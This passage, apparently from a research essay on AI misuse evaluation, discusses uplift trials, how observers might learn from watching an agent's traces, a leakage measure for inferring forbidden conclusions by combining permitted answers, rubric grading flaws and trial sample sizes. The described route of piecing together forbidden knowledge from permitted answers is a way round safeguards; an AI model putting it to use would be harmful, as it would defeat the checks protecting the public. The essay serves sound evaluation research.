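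Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a test of this kind. Teams of experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two set scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of the 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The graders judged what the experts and the model produced together, so the scores don't measure what the experts could do later on their own.

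OpenAI and Google also organize their assessments around what a model can do. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for classifying dangerous abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also describes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Evaluators can use a framework like this to decide which abilities to look for, but it doesn't distinguish between people who gain those abilities by asking the model and people who gain them by watching it work.

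None of these tests includes a person or model that only watches an agent work. The companies may have run tests with such an observer without publicizing them, since Epoch AI found that they disclose very little about many of their biology tests.

The nearest equivalents are research projects about AI learners. OpenAI compared student models trained on summaries with ones trained on exact reasoning, to measure what an AI observer gains from different views of the same work. Kaunismaa and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, scored a model on harmful tasks after harmless chemistry lessons, using a measure much like normalized skill transfer. They found that lessons from more distant subjects, such as general science, helped much less. The results of a test of observers therefore depend heavily on which harmless work it uses, and a result from one kind of work is weak evidence about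 agents' work in general.

### Novices with AI in a computer-based study

Zhang and colleagues found some of the largest gains in any uplift study. They gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with several AI models and working with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. They typically did one long task each and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

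The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without AI 5.1%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

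Such gains may not carry over to practice. Answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing it, and the Active Site trial, which tested physical work, found no significant benefit. Participants in the computer-based study also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how well they did.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, and novices with AI scored 25.3%. About four in five novices with AI said it had given them direct answers to key questions, and their responses often had the length and step-by-step lists typical of a model's writing. To some extent, then, the study measured how well people pass on what a model tells them.

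Testing participants while they still have AI would be the right measure if the concern were someone who keeps using it, but it is less informative about learning. In Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers, people who had used an AI assistant did worse than the others on a later quiz without it. AI help can therefore improve people's performance while reducing how much they learn.

AI gave participants no advantage on one task, a virology problem for which everyone received the scientific paper describing the relevant technique. People without AI scored 58.2% and people with it 53.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper saved everyone the search that AI would otherwise have helped with. If so, a single good document can help as much as several leading models, and the uplift from an agent's trace would depend heavily on what else the observer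 can read. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the models refused some requests.

### Measuring what an observer can infer

Most safety tests judge each of a model's answers separately. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) object that someone could ask only permitted questions and work out something forbidden by combining the answers. They propose measuring how much the answers change what that person believes.

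Let p₀ be the observer's confidence in a forbidden conclusion at the start, and p₁ their confidence after seeing the permitted material. The leakage is

leakage = p₁ × log₂(p₁ / p₀)

If there are several forbidden conclusions, evaluators add up the results for each. They leave out permitted conclusions, so an observer who becomes certain of something harmless adds nothing to the total. Mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, differs mainly in that it counts everything the observer learns about the question.

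The logarithm gives the gain in bits, where one bit is a doubling of confidence. Without the factor p₁, an observer whose confidence rose from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as one whose confidence rose from 10% to 90%, because both rises are ninefold, even though the first observer still knows almost nothing. Multiplying by p₁ gives the first observer a leakage of about 0.03 bits and the second about 2.9.

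Suppose a bakery wants to keep the oven setting for its best loaf secret. A rival knows that it is one of eight settings and considers them all equally likely. The bakery's agent answers harmless questions about the loaf, such as whether it needs steam, and each answer happens to rule out half of the remaining settings:

| Permitted answers so far | Settings left | Confidence in the true setting | Gain in bits | Leakage in bits |
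|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 3 | 3 |

After two answers, the rival's confidence in the true setting has risen fourfold, from 12.5% to 50%. That is a gain of 2 bits, and the leakage is 0.5 × 2 = 1 bit. If the answers also revealed which flour the bakery uses, and the bakery didn't mind, the leakage would still be 1 bit.

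The first answer adds 0.25 bits of leakage and the third adds 2, although each rules out half of the remaining settings. An evaluator who saw only the third answer would have no reason to think it leaked more than the first. For the same reason, limiting the leakage from each answer gives only a loose limit on leakage from the whole conversation. Glukhov and colleagues can guarantee that the total stays within the limit for one answer multiplied by the number of answers, plus an allowance for how the answers depend on one another.

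An evaluator could apply the same measure to an agent's trace by recording an observer's confidence before and after the observer reads it. If the bakery's agent adjusted the oven where the rival could see, the rival might use the trace to rule out several settings at once.

To use the measure, evaluators must know the forbidden question in advance, along with its possible answers and the correct one, and in practice they seldom do. Knowing all this is feasible for a bakery with one secret, but evaluators can't write the question for a dual-use procedure if they haven't thought of its harmful use.

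Evaluators also need to know how confident the observer is. Glukhov and colleagues used language models as observers and gave them multiple-choice questions, so they could read the probability each model assigned to each option. People can only report their confidence, and their reports are often inaccurate. When participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they were 100% confident, they averaged about 45% accuracy with AI and 35% without it.

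The leakage formula also doesn't measure uplift. It compares what the observer learns with what they already believed, while uplift depends on what they could have found out elsewhere. If the head baker had named the setting in a magazine interview, the agent's two answers would still leak 1 bit to a rival who hadn't read it, but they would provide no uplift. Evaluators could correct for this by letting observers search for the answer first. Even then, the formula would measure only the rival's knowledge of the oven, which might not be enough for him to bake good bread.

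### When the right words hide a wrong step

A procedure is harder to grade than a multiple-choice answer because the method described can sound right but not work. Kaunismaa and colleagues faced this problem when they scored models' answers about hazardous chemistry, since they could not test the procedures.

Evaluators often mark such answers with a rubric. In this case, the rubric was a list of technical terms that good answers tend to contain, and the score was the number of those terms that appeared. A bread recipe marked this way would get full marks for including words such as "yeast", "knead" and "rise", even if it told the baker to put the dough in the oven before letting it rise.

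Kaunismaa and colleagues developed an alternative in which an AI model compares each answer with several reference answers and rates how well it meets three or four goals that all the reference answers share. To test both methods, they had another model insert realistic mistakes into good answers. The rubric score dropped for 10.5% of the mistakes, while the comparison score dropped for 50.9%.

Human experts also chose the better answer in each of 120 pairs. The comparison method agreed with them 88% of the time. The rubric, which counts keywords, agreed 75% of the time, barely more than the 72% that always choosing the longer answer would have achieved.

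Good work also scored low on the rubric. Published, expert-vetted procedures for harmless chemistry contained about 40% of the keywords. Answers from Llama, the weaker model, contained about the same share, while those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 82%. Under the comparison method, the published procedures scored well ahead of both models. One explanation is that the keywords came from answers by strong AI models, so writing that resembled those answers scored higher on the rubric.

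This could seriously distort a test of AI observers. A student model trained on a teacher's work may pick up the teacher's vocabulary without its skill, and a rubric would then show uplift where there was none. A person who learned a method but described it in their own words might score too low. The comparison method reduces both problems, but it still missed about half of the planted mistakes, and it relies on an AI judge that may be wrong about chemistry.

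Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing tasks they can check directly. If an observer has to repair a program, for example, evaluators can run the program's tests. This is another reason to use harmless stand-ins, although evaluators must then argue that success at the stand-in predicts success at the harmful task.

### How many people a trial needs

Even with perfect marking, a trial can miss a real effect because it has too few participants. Suppose 6% of people complete a difficult task without a certain kind of help, which is about the rate in the Active Site trial, and the help doubles this to 12%. Evaluators usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. They also want a good chance of detecting a difference that does exist, which statisticians call power, and the usual target is 80%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

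n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₂ − r₁)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two completion rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, for a two-sided test that would detect either a rise or a fall, and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.06 and 0.12, this becomes

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036 ≈ 353

The trial needs about 355 people in each group, or 710 in all. A trial with about 76 in each group, like Active Site's, would detect the doubling only about a quarter of the time.

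Most trials have been much smaller than that. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including studies with 8, 10, 30 and 57 participants and one with 15 teams. Several found no significant uplift, but a trial with eight people was unlikely to detect any unless the effect was very large.

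*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that even 80% power is too low for safety tests, because overlooking a model that makes a catastrophe possible would be worse than wrongly suspecting a safe one. Researchers in most fields worry more about false alarms. The paper recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. In the example, that would take about 585 people in each group.

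A trial of whether watching an agent helps people would probably need to be larger still, because its comparison group would get a written explanation, which will usually help too. If the explanation raised completion from 6% to 9%, and seeing the trace raised it to 12%, evaluators would need more than 1,600 people in each of those two groups to have 80% power to detect the 3-percentage-point difference.

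Laboratory trials on this scale are hardly practical. Someone has to observe the participants throughout, both for safety and to collect data. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that measuring uplift directly is expensive and slow, while AI systems change quickly, and conclude that direct measurement can play only a strictly limited role in keeping risk assessments up to date. They suggest using large, rigorous studies to develop cheaper benchmarks.

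Choosing participants is also difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that evaluators can't recruit terrorists. They have to guess which characteristics of a real attacker matter and look for volunteers who have them. Some organizations use their own employees or people with security clearances, but staff at an AI company may be more technically skilled than many attackers. A test of observers would also need volunteers who read long traces as patiently as attackers would, and it is hard to know how patient attackers are.

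Evaluators can use fewer participants if they score how far each person gets instead of only whether they finish. They could also start with tasks that more people can complete. Software exercises are cheaper than biology experiments and don't need supervision in a lab, so a trial in which several hundred people watch an agent repair programs is much more feasible than one that size in biology.

### Whether existing trials already cover watching

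Evaluators could reasonably answer that they don't need to test observers separately. A participant in an uplift trial can ask the AI to demonstrate a method as well as explain it. If the AI is an agent, he may also see its steps, and anything he learns from them counts toward his score. Someone who can only watch harmless work presumably learns less than someone who can also ask questions, so a large trial that found little uplift among participants who could ask anything should reassure us about observers too.

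Testing what observers learn also has to compete with other priorities, because good human trials are scarce. MCNAIR has urged Anthropic to scale up the trials it already runs and to commission independent assessments. Safeguards may also be weaker against direct questions than against learning from traces, and people who can get an answer by asking have little reason to study traces. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

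This reasoning is sound, but it applies only when a trial finds little uplift. Anthropic already assumes that several of its models could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to misuse chemistry or biology, and it relies on safeguards to block that help. Evaluators then need to know how much people can still learn from permitted work while the safeguards are on. A refusal test doesn't measure this, and an uplift trial without safeguards would probably overstate it, because participants would get direct answers that real users wouldn't.

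Existing trials also leave out much of what makes watching a concern. Participants can usually use the AI until the end, so their scores mix what they learned with what the AI did for them. They work only on the stand-in task, so the trials don't test whether they could apply the same procedure to something else. Trials with human participants also can't measure what AI systems learn.

Evaluators could fill part of this gap without recruiting human participants. They could give one copy of a model traces of an agent doing harmless software exercises, a second copy a written explanation of similar length, and a third its own successful attempts. All three would then try new exercises, including some with a different purpose. Because each attempt costs little and a computer can mark it, evaluators could run hundreds in each condition. The results would apply only to AI observers, but if the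 traces were no more useful than the explanation, there would be less reason to pay for a large trial with people.
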